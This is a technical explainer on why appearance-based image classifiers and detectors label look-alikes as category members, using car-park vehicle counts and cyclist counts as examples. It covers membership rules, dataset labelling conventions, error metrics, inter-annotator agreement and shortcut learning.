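# When image classifiers mistake look-alikes for members of a category

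## What appearance-based classification is and how it goes wrong

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "car", "dog" or "cyclist". An object detector marks regions of a picture with boxes and assigns each box a category. Traffic engineers use these programs to count road users, and driver-assistance systems use them to find people in the road. Most are appearance-based classifiers, which use only the visible features of the image. They do not take into account facts the picture does not show, such as what a thing is for or whether its owner is coming back. They can therefore give a category's label to something that has the category's most conspicuous features but does not meet its definition.

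A camera at the gate of a car park is connected to a detector that counts arriving vehicles. When someone pushes a shopping cart past the gate, the count goes up by one. The operator wants to know how many spaces remain, so the written membership rule for this job defines a vehicle as a motor vehicle that will fill a space. A car that meets this rule is an instance. The cart is a non-instance, so the count is wrong by one. The cart is also a look-alike, because it has wheels and a metal body like a car. Other jobs use different rules, and Stanford's *handcart.n.01*, an entry in an object catalogue, defines a handcart as a "wheeled vehicle".

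The shopping cart example is invented, but a parking survey in *Stretching Rubber, Not Budgets* (2025) had a similar problem without using a camera. Golfers drive their carts through one restaurant's car park but may not park there, so the carts have to be left out of the count. The counting equipment relies on wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. Two-seater golf carts have wheelbases of 64 to 67 inches, similar to those of the motorcycles and scooters in the smallest vehicle class, so the equipment could not reliably distinguish them and exclude only the carts.

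In *Classifying Urban Locations by Cyclist Facility Usage and Directional Alignment*, He, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf detector on stills from motion-triggered cameras in Tempe, Arizona, to count passing cyclists. The detector also reported parked bicycles, and it reported the same one again each time a passer-by set off the camera. The team had to add a filter that discarded positions with repeated detections over five minutes or more. At one location, the detector also reported tree foliage as a bicycle at night.

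The foliage is mislabelled, but the parked bicycle really is a bicycle, and the mistake comes when a count treats that correct label as evidence of a cyclist. Street-scene datasets distinguish bicycles from cyclists in different ways. nuImages, a self-driving research dataset, records having a rider as an attribute, which Dataset Ninja describes as a property that can change while the category stays the same. Waymo has separate classes for "Bicyclist" and "Bicycle". *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset of street images from Gothenburg, defines a cyclist as a bicycle together with at least one person travelling with it, including a rider stopped at a traffic light. Someone pushing a bicycle gets two labels, pedestrian and bicycle. YOLO11, one of the detectors trained for the paper, identified people pushing bicycles correctly but sometimes also reported a cyclist.

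A state condition is a part of the rule that concerns what is happening to the thing now, such as being ridden. The cart at the gate would not be a car under any circumstances, but the bicycle fails only on its state, and only for a category that requires a rider or current use. A better bicycle detector would not help the cyclist count here, and might well make it worse by finding more parked bicycles. The same problem occurs with other objects. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) reports a detector that fired on construction equipment which was present in the street but not in use. The detector identified the equipment correctly, but there was no active site.

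### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the program as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which give the strengths of red, green and blue. A neural network (a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it) turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, the features. Some features respond to edges or patches of colour and others to larger patterns such as a wheel, though most have no neat name. The last step multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

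s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Here the f's are the features, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and s is the score. For a single category, the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The program outputs the label if p reaches a threshold chosen by its developers or users.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vehicle detector has three features, for wheels, a boxy metal body and a windscreen, with weights 3, 1 and 2, and b = −2.5. None of these features represents a motor or a parking space. A car seen from the front has feature values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a score of 2.8 and p = 0.94. The shopping cart has 0.9, 0.8 and 0, so its score is 1.0 and p = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as vehicles. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes the cart and keeps the car. But a second car, half hidden behind a pillar, has 0.8 for wheels, 0.8 for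 the body and 0 for the windscreen, which is out of view. Its p is 0.67, lower than the cart's, so no threshold can accept this car and reject the cart.

He and colleagues set a very low threshold of 0.10 to keep detections of small and night-time cyclists. One drawback was that they needed extra filters for parked bicycles and foliage.

### Fixed lists, text matching and yes-or-no questions

Many classifiers have a fixed list of categories and compute a score for each. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e raised to each category's score by the sum of these values over the whole list. The probabilities add up to one, so some category always ranks highest, even if the thing in the picture belongs to none of them. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, gives the example of classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition.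 The list has more than 100 kinds of dog but no plain "dog", so an unfamiliar dog is labelled as a particular breed. Such a specific label makes the system seem more confident than it is. Similarly, a classifier whose list is "car, bus, truck, bicycle" will give a cart one of those four labels unless the list also includes "none of these" or the user sets a minimum score.

Mueller also points out that people define many categories by rule or function (a hunting dog is one that points or retrieves). Mueller expects classifiers to have trouble with such categories on new images unless training deals with them specifically.

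CLIP, the model that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, has no fixed list. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. The developers trained both on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that the embeddings of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not. To classify a picture, the user writes a prompt for each candidate category, for instance "A photo of a cyclist." The program then computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding e and each text embedding t:

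cos(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A multiplier scales the similarities before a softmax turns them into probabilities. During training the developers let the multiplier grow as large as 100, at which point small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. For example, if a picture's similarity is 0.27 with "cyclist" and 0.25 with "parked bicycle" (again invented numbers), the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

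With only one prompt, there is no second similarity score to compare, so the user has to set a threshold on the score itself. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested both single prompts and pairs of prompts on about 1,200 images of real things and look-alikes in 16 categories, including bikes and cars. The look-alikes were toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances. With a single prompt and a threshold, at best 69 per cent of the images were classified correctly. A pair of prompts, one for the real object and one for "an object that looks like" it, reached 81 per cent. The 69 per cent is a rather poor result, since about 700 of the images were look-alikes and a program that always answered "look-alike" would score about 58 per cent. The pair does better, but somebody has to think of the alternative prompt. These figures do not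 carry over directly to the cyclist count, because a statue of a bicycle is a different problem from a real bicycle without a rider.

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text in reply. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual parts: a network that encodes the image, a language model, and a connecting network that aligns the two. A user can ask "Is there a bicycle here?" and treat the "Yes" or "No" as a label.

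The model's one-word answer also comes from a score, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment* (2024) uses only the model's raw values for the two answers, y for "Yes" and n for "No", and computes eʸ/(eʸ + eⁿ). The choice of method can change the label. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "No" has 0.10 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.30 by the first method and 0.75 by the second, so with a threshold of 0.5 the first gives the label "No" and the second gives "Yes".

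The wording of the question matters at least as much. The correct answer to "Is there a bicycle here?" is "Yes" for a parked bicycle, so anyone who uses that question to count cyclists will count parked bicycles even if the model never makes a mistake. Asking "Is someone riding a bicycle here?" avoids this problem, because the correct answer for a parked bicycle is "No".

### Counting the errors

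Developers adjust a classifier's weights on a training set, a collection of images labelled with the right answers. They then measure its performance on a test set, which they keep out of training. The same bicycle can appear in many frames of street images, so Rasch and Pai kept their sets separate by dividing the data by scene. They used 80 per cent of scenes for training, 10 per cent for checking progress and 10 per cent for the test.

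Suppose the test set for a cyclist detector has 1,000 pictures, 200 with a cyclist and 800 without, and the results are these:

| | Detector reports a cyclist | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyclist present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No cyclist present | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The 40 pictures in which the detector reports a cyclist and there is none are false positives. A picture of a parked bicycle mistaken for a cyclist would be one example. The false-positive rate is their share of the pictures without a cyclist, 40/800, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of the detector's positive reports that are correct, 180/220, or about 82 per cent. Recall is the share of real cyclists that it finds, 180/200, or 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all pictures that it classifies correctly, 94 per cent.

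Precision depends on how common cyclists are, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. On a quiet street where only 20 pictures in 1,000 have a cyclist, the same detector, still with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, would find 18 of the 20 but also report cyclists in 49 of the 980 pictures without one, so its precision would fall to 27 per cent.

A model can achieve high recall by answering "Yes" to almost every question, as some early vision-language models did. Li and colleagues asked such models whether particular objects were in a picture, and for half the questions the object was absent. When they picked the absent objects at random, the model mPLUG-Owl had a recall of 99.5 per cent and a precision of 51.7. It answered "Yes" to 96 per cent of all questions, a false-positive rate of about 93 per cent, which resemblance can hardly explain. These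 results date from 2023 and are no guide to current models, but the test is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) runs it with 9,000 pairs of image and question. In a harder version, the absent objects are ones that often appear beside those in the picture. A context cue is something that often accompanies instances of a category and can trigger the label without them.

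All these measures need a correct answer for each picture or event. Comparing totals cannot replace them, because missed riders and extra detections can cancel out. The Tempe system counted 1,823 cycling events, 92.9 per cent of the 1,963 counted by a person who went through every image. He and colleagues state that they could not compute precision or recall for events, because the manual count recorded totals without matching individual events to the system's output. Their review of flagged cases found that most surplus events came from counting the same cyclist twice, so parked bicycles were probably not a large part of the final count once the filter was in place.

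### Errors of other kinds

A classifier can also make the opposite error and miss an unusual member of the category. Rasch and Pai found that their detectors had difficulty with fallen or folded bicycles and e-scooters, which they attribute to the small number of such examples in the dataset. A fallen bicycle is still a bicycle, so missing it lowers a bicycle detector's recall. Lowering the threshold may recover the fallen bicycle, but it will also tend to let in more look-alikes.

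Sometimes the fault is in the data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of traffic datasets, describes an image in the Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset where a single box marks a rider and her passenger as one cyclist. The survey treats this as a labelling error that may confuse a model in training. The same box would be correct under the MicroVision definition, which requires "at least one person", so whether a label is wrong depends on the definition used. Careful annotators also disagree. Three people independently labelled 258 of the MicroVision images, and Rasch and Pai measured their agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 for cyclists, 0.76 for stationary bicycles and 0.68 for small stationary bicycles.

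A wrong label in the test set can make a correct detection look like a false positive. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for examining vision models' errors, lists a car detector's false positives with a suggested cause for each. One suggested cause is a picture of a car on a champagne bottle's label. Another is that the car was small and the reference data possibly inaccurate, in which case the detector may have been right. These causes are guesses, and only a person who checks the image against the rule for what counts as a car can determine whether the detector or the reference data is wrong.

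Finally, an attacker can create an adversarial example by making small changes to an image's pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that are calculated to make the classifier output a wrong label. Removing the changes normally restores the original label. The cases of the cart and the parked bicycle involve no such changes, so protection against altered images may not help with them.

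## Deciding what counts as a member of the category

Counting a classifier's errors first requires a written membership rule, because a label is right or wrong only relative to a rule. Suppose the car-park operator hires two people to check whether each of the same 500 gate pictures shows a vehicle, but doesn't define "vehicle". If one counts mobility scooters and the other doesn't, they will report different error counts for the same detector, even though neither has made a mistake.

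### Conditions, and what a photograph can settle

A rule can contain conditions on visible parts, on origin or material, on function and on current state. The operator's rule, "a motor vehicle that will fill a space", is short, but written out in full it has all four:

- Visible parts: it has wheels and a body.
- Origin or material: it is a full-sized vehicle, as opposed to a toy, a model or a picture.
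- Function: its makers built it to carry people or goods on the road under its own power.
- Current state: it is entering the car park and will stay in a space.

The condition on parts is the easiest to check from a photograph, if nothing blocks the view and the object is not too far away. A photograph is less reliable evidence of origin. Mueller points out that pictures rarely contain information about real-world size, and most classifiers at the time (2020) could make little or no use of it. A close-up of a good model car may therefore look just like a real car, unless something of known size, such as a hand, is in the frame.

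People have to infer what an object in a photograph is for by recognising the kind of object and drawing on what they already know about its use. This inference is safe enough for mass-produced objects such as shopping carts, but less safe for a car whose owner has removed the engine.

A single picture can settle some questions about current state but not others. It can show that a person is sitting on a bicycle. But Rasch and Pai also count someone mounting a bicycle as a cyclist, and a still of a person with one foot on a pedal and the other on the ground could show someone getting on or getting off. Their published definition does not mention getting off. A few seconds of video would show which is happening. No picture from the gate can show whether a car will stay in a space, because that depends on what happens in the next few minutes.

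When a picture cannot show whether a condition is met, whoever writes the rule can replace the condition with something the camera can record. For example, the operator might count each vehicle that enters through the gate and does not come back out within five minutes. The Tempe filter for parked bicycles was a substitute of this kind. Such substitutes introduce their own errors: the filter would presumably also discard a cyclist who stood in one place for several minutes. Another option is to let labellers answer "cannot tell" and to report those pictures separately.

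Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a format for writing such rules down. A card at the top records what the system is for, where it will operate, which classes exist and who may change the document. Below it come individual instructions for labellers, divided into standard scenarios for the common case, edge-case scenarios for rare or ambiguous situations, and exception scenarios for undesired input. In that format, a rule for cyclists might look like this:

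- Standard: label a bicycle and the person travelling on it, together, as one cyclist.
- Edge case: when a person is pushing a bicycle, label a pedestrian and a bicycle.
- Exception: if the bicycle and rider are on a poster or in a reflection, give no label.

The evidence for the format is limited so far. Peng and colleagues tried it on one automotive case and compared it with a list of 18 known types of labelling error. The comparison suggests that the format addresses the causes of those errors, but showing that labellers make fewer of them would require counting the errors in labels made with and without the format.

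### Five kinds of non-instance

Every non-instance fails at least one condition, and the condition it fails gives a way to sort them.

| Kind of non-instance | Condition it fails | Example for the vehicle count | Example for the cyclist count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context without the object | Visible parts | Empty parking bay | Cycle helmet hanging on a railing |
| Chance resemblance | Visible parts | Shed with two round windows | Tree foliage at night |
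| Depiction or replica | Origin or material | Toy car, poster of a car | Statue of a cyclist |
| Same parts, another function | Function | Shopping cart, office chair | Person on an exercise bike |
| Wrong state | Current state | Car that turns round at the gate | Parked bicycle, person pushing a bicycle |

Some pictures fail more than one condition. For example, a poster of a parked bicycle shows neither a real bicycle nor a rider. To give each picture a single place in the table, a labeller can ask four questions in order and classify the picture by the first "no": does it show an object with the right parts, is the object real, does it have the right function, and is it in the right state? If the object is missing, the picture is a "chance resemblance" when something in it has roughly the object's shape, and "context without the object" when it shows only things that usually accompany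 the object.

Whether something counts as a member of the category depends on the rule for membership as much as on the picture. For example, a parked bicycle counts if a city wants to know how full its bicycle racks are.

Industry guidelines cover some of the same kinds. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) quotes the guidelines for labelling pedestrians in driving data from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Labellers must leave out mannequins, statues, dummies, billboards, posters and reflections, all of which are depictions or replicas. They must also leave out indoor pedestrians, who are real people, presumably because a car on the road won't meet them. A rule can therefore exclude genuine members of the everyday category when the task doesn't require labelling them.

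### Ten pictures under three rules

WordNet is a database of English that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, from the general to the specific. The *bicycle* entry in Stanford's BEHAVIOR catalogue reproduces the part of the hierarchy in which bicycles come under wheeled vehicles, wheeled vehicles under vehicles, and vehicles under conveyances. A vehicle is "a conveyance that transports people or objects", and a conveyance is "something that serves as a means of transportation".

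The table compares this definition with the operator's rule and with Rasch and Pai's definition of a cyclist. Each row covers only the object named in it, so the tow truck itself does not count. For a person with a bicycle, the two vehicle columns apply to the bicycle alone, and the last column applies to the person and bicycle together.

| Picture | Vehicle (WordNet) | Vehicle (car-park count) | Cyclist (Rasch and Pai) |
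|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving in to park | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truck arriving on the back of a tow truck | Yes | Cannot tell | No |
| Rider waiting at a red light | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parked bicycle | Yes | No | No |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Yes | No | No |
| Shopping cart | Yes | No | No |
| Office chair | No | No | No |
| Toy car | No | No | No |
| Poster of a car | No | No | No |
| Cycle helmet on a railing | No | No | No |

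Suppose a detector reports a vehicle in each of the first six pictures and in none of the others. It has made no mistakes under WordNet's definition, but at least four of its six reports are false positives under the operator's rule, which makes its precision at most 33 per cent.

The towed truck is uncertain because the picture does not show whether the driver will leave it in a space or take it away again. A self-driving car must avoid the truck either way, so a rule written for self-driving cars would have "yes" in this row.

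The answer for the office chair is "no" throughout, although one person could push another down a corridor in it. Whether it then "serves as a means of transportation" depends on whether the phrase refers to the chair's intended use or its actual use at the time. Anyone who writes a condition on function should specify which use they mean.

### Conventions in published data

The dictionary definition of a vehicle is also a poor guide to how people use the word. In *All Vehicles are Cars*, Vreeswijk, van de Sande and colleagues (2012) examined the ImageNet pictures labelled "vehicle" rather than a more specific type such as "jeep". Most show cars and buses. The team then trained one classifier on these pictures and another on an equal number of pictures drawn from the specific types. The first classifier's 35 highest-ranked pictures were all of cars, while the second's also included boats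 and bikes.

Each classifier outperformed the other on pictures labelled under the convention it was trained on. The scores are average precision, which summarises precision over a whole ranking and is 1 for a perfect ranking. On new pictures labelled "vehicle", the classifier trained on such pictures scored 0.39, and the one trained on pictures labelled by specific type scored 0.11. On pictures labelled by specific type, they scored 0.49 and 0.59 respectively. The methods are old, but the problem lies in the labels, so a newer classifier trained on the same labels would have it too.

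Vreeswijk and colleagues conclude that when people think of a vehicle, they picture a car. They inferred this without asking anyone, from pictures that ImageNet's developers had found with image searches and paid workers had then checked. Almost all the pictures for "self-propelled vehicle" were of military vehicles, which probably reflects who uses that phrase rather than what most people imagine.

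Datasets of street scenes differ on whether a person beside a bicycle counts as a cyclist. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset of laser scans, defines a bicyclist as someone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one. *Improved generalization of cyclist detection on security cameras* (Nardi, Padilha and colleagues, 2023) excludes people who are standing next to a bicycle or pushing one. Someone locking a bicycle to a railing would therefore be a bicyclist in one dataset and a pedestrian in the other. A system trained on one definition would appear to make errors if its developers tested it against the other.

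The meaning of "bicycle" varies too. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, a guide for labelling activities in video, includes skateboards and foot-powered scooters in the term. It also gives golf carts as an example of a vehicle, though the restaurant's parking survey had to leave them out.

Even a single dataset can use more than one convention. Waymo has separate classes for bicycles and cyclists, but not for the boxes drawn on camera images. According to Waymo's *Perception* page, these boxes have only three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists), so a bicycle without a rider has no box class of its own. *nuScenes* (2020), another driving dataset, has 23 classes, including separate ones for strollers, wheelchairs and things that people push or pull. Its detection task merges some classes and drops others, including those three, which leaves ten. Labellers did not box the individual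 bicycles in a bicycle rack, and the scoring ignores racks, so a bicycle in a rack counts as neither an instance nor a non-instance.

*D²-City* (2019), a collection of dashcam videos from China, avoids the choice. Labellers drew one box around the bicycle and another around the rider, and gave both the same group number. A user can combine the two boxes to count cyclists, or count riderless bicycles by finding those with no rider in their group. This is the safest way to label for a team that does not yet know which rule it will need, although it means drawing more boxes.

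Nardi and colleagues also started with separate boxes for bicycles and people. Their program merged each bicycle's box with the person's box that overlapped it most, however small the overlap, and labelled the result a cyclist. The team had picked out images of people riding, which limits the damage. But if one of those images also had a labelled parked bicycle with a spectator in front of it, the program would label the pair a cyclist, even though the team's written definition excludes that case.

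Conventions differ most sharply on depictions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 artistic renditions of things in 200 ImageNet categories. A classifier must label a cartoon of a lighthouse "lighthouse" to be correct. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists "toys", "sculptures" and "plush objects" among the search terms for the collection. By contrast, the original ImageNet instructions specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", and in the test by Cohen and colleagues, toys and statues were look-alikes that a model had to reject. ImageNet-R has a different purpose, which is to test whether a classifier can still recognise a category in an unfamiliar style. That ability doesn't help at the car-park gate, where a classifier that excels at it may well count a car on a poster.

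### Whether everyday categories have definitions at all

A long-standing objection to setting strict conditions for membership is that ordinary categories do not have them. In *Family Resemblances*, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) asked people to list the attributes of things in categories such as vehicles, where the examples ranged from cars to lifts. Few attributes applied to every member of a category, and the most typical members had the most in common with the others. Mueller, summarizing later research, similarly describes people's categories as having better and worse examples, unclear cases, and non-members that resemble members to varying degrees.

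Adding a condition on function does not fix the definition. In *Do Artifact Concepts Have Cores?*, Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson (1992) described unusual objects to people and asked what they were. People often didn't use a category's name for an object that had the usual function but a strange form, and often did use it for an object that looked normal but served another purpose.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised the same difficulty in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly applies to a car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied that year with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck has all the parts and history of a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the ban was meant for it.

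The objection seems right about the English word "vehicle", but the operator's job depends on which things take up parking spaces. The operator is free to stipulate a rule for that purpose and call whatever meets it a vehicle. Hart himself thought that someone has to decide the unclear cases by considering what the ban is for. Whoever writes a membership rule can do this in advance for the cases likely to come up at this particular gate, and leave roller skates and memorials for later.

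Stipulating a definition does not remove every borderline case. Mueller notes that people readily make up categories for an occasion, such as "things to take on a camping trip", and that these have better and worse members just as familiar categories do. "Things that will fill a parking space" is one such category, and a motorcycle that shares a bay with two others is a doubtful member. Readers may also misunderstand the count. Someone who sees "412 vehicles" in the operator's monthly figures will take "vehicles" in its everyday sense unless the operator prints the rule next to the number.

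### Testing the rule on two labellers

The author of a rule usually knows what it was supposed to mean, so a better test is to give it to two other people and have them label the same pictures without consulting each other. Suppose they label 200 pictures for the cyclist count, with these results:

| | Second labeller: cyclist | Second labeller: no cyclist | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First labeller: cyclist | 40 | 10 | 50 |
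| First labeller: no cyclist | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 pictures, or 90 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur even if both labelled at random, provided each still said "cyclist" a quarter of the time. They would then both say "cyclist" to 0.25 × 0.25 of the pictures and both say "no cyclist" to 0.75 × 0.75, which adds up to 62.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which Rasch and Pai also used, measures how far the observed agreement pₒ exceeds the chance agreement pₑ, as a share of the most by which it could:

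κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when instances are rare. Suppose the two labellers had both said "cyclist" for only 5 pictures and "no cyclist" for 175, and had disagreed on the other 20, again with 10 in each direction. They would still agree on 90 per cent of the pictures, but chance alone would produce 86 per cent agreement, and kappa would be only 0.28. The earlier kappa of 0.73 is also fairly rough because it comes from only 200 pictures. By the usual approximation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.84.

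The 20 disputed pictures are more useful than the coefficient. If 14 of them show a person with one foot on a pedal, the rule needs a clause on getting on and off. If the other six show tiny figures at the far end of the street, setting a minimum size might help, but rewording the rule will not. Rasch and Pai's labellers seem to have had this second problem. Their kappa was low for small stationary bicycles but 1.00 for large ones, which suggests that they agreed on what a stationary bicycle is but had trouble seeing the small ones. After the rule is changed, the labellers should repeat the test on new pictures, because they will remember the old ones.

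Labellers can agree closely even when their rule doesn't suit the job. Two labellers who follow Kitware's guide will agree that golf carts are vehicles, but the restaurant's count will still be wrong. Labellers may also fail to follow a good rule. Waymo's guidelines tell them to include small carried items, such as a handbag or umbrella, in the region they mark as a pedestrian. Vats and colleagues show two moments of one scene in which the labels match this guideline at the first moment but not at the second.

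Some teams now give the written rule to a model instead of a person. Vats and colleagues tested this with the pedestrian guidelines on 101 images that they had checked by hand for compliance. They scored each system on how closely the regions it marked overlapped with the correct ones, with 100 being a perfect match. GroundedSAM, which works from short prompts, scored 75 with a one-word prompt and 20 with the full guidelines. Gemini 2.5, a general vision-language model from Google, scored 68 with the single word and 69 with the full guidelines. The score rose to 81 when the team had the model mark the pedestrians and then check the result against the relevant guidelines, over several rounds. The test set is small, and the team that compiled it also designed the highest-scoring method.

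## How training leads a classifier to accept look-alikes

Most classifiers learn only from labeled pictures, without being given the rule for membership in the category. A condition in that rule can therefore affect training only if it changes the label of at least one training picture.

For a single category, training usually adjusts the weights to minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. If p is the classifier's output for a picture and y is the label (1 for a vehicle, 0 for anything else), the loss is

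L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

An output of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss if the label is "vehicle" and 3.0 if it is "not a vehicle". The loss depends only on the output and the label, so a network that detects wheels and one that determines what an object is for have the same loss if their outputs are the same.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose the car-park detector is trained on pictures of cars and vans labelled "vehicle" and pictures of pedestrians and bollards labelled "not a vehicle". The rule "has wheels" fits every label. So does "has wheels and is used for road transport", which is closer to what the operator wants.

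| Picture | In the training set | Correct label | "Has wheels" | "Has wheels and serves for road transport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Van | Yes | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Pedestrian | Yes | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle |
| Bollard | Yes | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle |
| Shopping cart | No | Not a vehicle | Vehicle | Not a vehicle |
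| Office chair | No | Not a vehicle | Vehicle | Not a vehicle |

The labels fit more than one rule. Another ten thousand cars and pedestrians would not help, because both rules would fit those too. Only a near-miss negative, a look-alike correctly labeled as a non-member, can distinguish between the rules. The cyclist detector has the same problem if every bicycle in its training pictures has a rider, because "contains a bicycle" then fits the labels just as well as "contains someone riding a bicycle".

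Jia, Abbott and colleagues describe a version of this problem in *Visual Concept Learning*. People who see a few pictures of Dalmatians take the category to be Dalmatians, although "dogs" and "animals" fit the pictures too. A conventional classifier with no negative examples has no basis for choosing between these categories. Jia and colleagues built a program that can choose, because it treats the examples as a random sample from the category. If a category has n kinds of member, the probability of drawing N particular examples is (1/n)ᴺ, so each example favours narrower categories. If "things with wheels" covers four times as many kinds of thing as "road vehicles", five pictures of road vehicles are 4⁵, or 1,024, times more probable under the narrower category. The absence of carts from the pictures therefore counts as evidence against the wider one. Cross-entropy training does not use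 absences in this way. The program also had a limitation, because it could choose only among categories in the ImageNet hierarchy, which does not include categories such as "things that will fill a space at this gate".

When several rules fit the training data, the design of the network affects which one it learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, and nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended rule. The network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the arrangement changed. Position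 was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture.

Chance also affects which shortcuts a classifier learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that training runs could produce models with different shortcuts even when they differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. Two versions of the vehicle detector trained with different seeds could therefore have the same test score but classify the cart differently.

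Some shortcuts improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the picture, so a classifier that ignored the ink would probably have scored worse. In the gate pictures, by contrast, a detector that checked for more than wheels would score just as well as one that checked only for wheels, but nothing in the training favours it.

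### A toy score for vehicles

Suppose the vehicle detector computes a score s by adding 4 if it finds wheels and 1 if it finds a seat, then subtracting 2. These weights are invented. As before, the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts s to a probability. The cart in the table has no child seat.

| Thing | Wheels | Seat | s | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
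| Park bench | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Shopping cart | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Office chair | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector is right about the pedestrian, the bench and the car, and wrong about the cart and the office chair. The chair gets the same score as the car because of the seat feature, which seems sensible to include since vehicles that carry people need seats. But an object can have many of the parts a vehicle needs without serving as a vehicle, and adding a feature for backrests would only raise the chair's score further.

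Changing the weights would not help either, because the car and the chair have the same feature values and so get the same score whatever the weights are. If the developers added as many office chairs as cars to the training set, with correct labels, the loss on those pictures would be lowest at p = 0.5 for both. With 99 cars for every chair, it would be lowest at 0.99, and the detector would still count the chair as a car. Near-miss negatives work only if the network can extract a feature that differs between the two, such as a windscreen or a number plate. A deep network can often learn one because it can adjust its features as well as its weights, and a later section covers how well this works as a repair. But the new feature is still a visible sign of function, and another look-alike may have it too.

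### Why the easier feature tends to win

Training changes the weights in small steps. For one picture, the change in the weight of feature f is proportional to (y − p) × f, the remaining error multiplied by the feature's value. If the classifier's output for a car is 0.5, the error is 0.5. Once the wheels alone raise the output to 0.95, the error is 0.05 and each step is a tenth as large, so the classifier learns other features of cars much more slowly. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

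Suppose every car in the training set has wheels with a feature value of 1 and a number plate with a value of 0.2, because the plate is small and often blurred. The negative examples have neither. If both weights start at zero, the plate's weight stays at a fifth of the wheels' weight throughout training, and the plate's contribution to a car's score (weight times value) is a twenty-fifth of the wheels' contribution. A cart with wheels but no plate then gets 96 per cent of the evidence a car gets, even though the plate predicted the training labels perfectly.

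Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied what happens when the easier feature is also less reliable. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment with artificial data, the harder feature indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time and the easier one 85 per cent, but the easier one was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the easier feature more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and more layers increased it.

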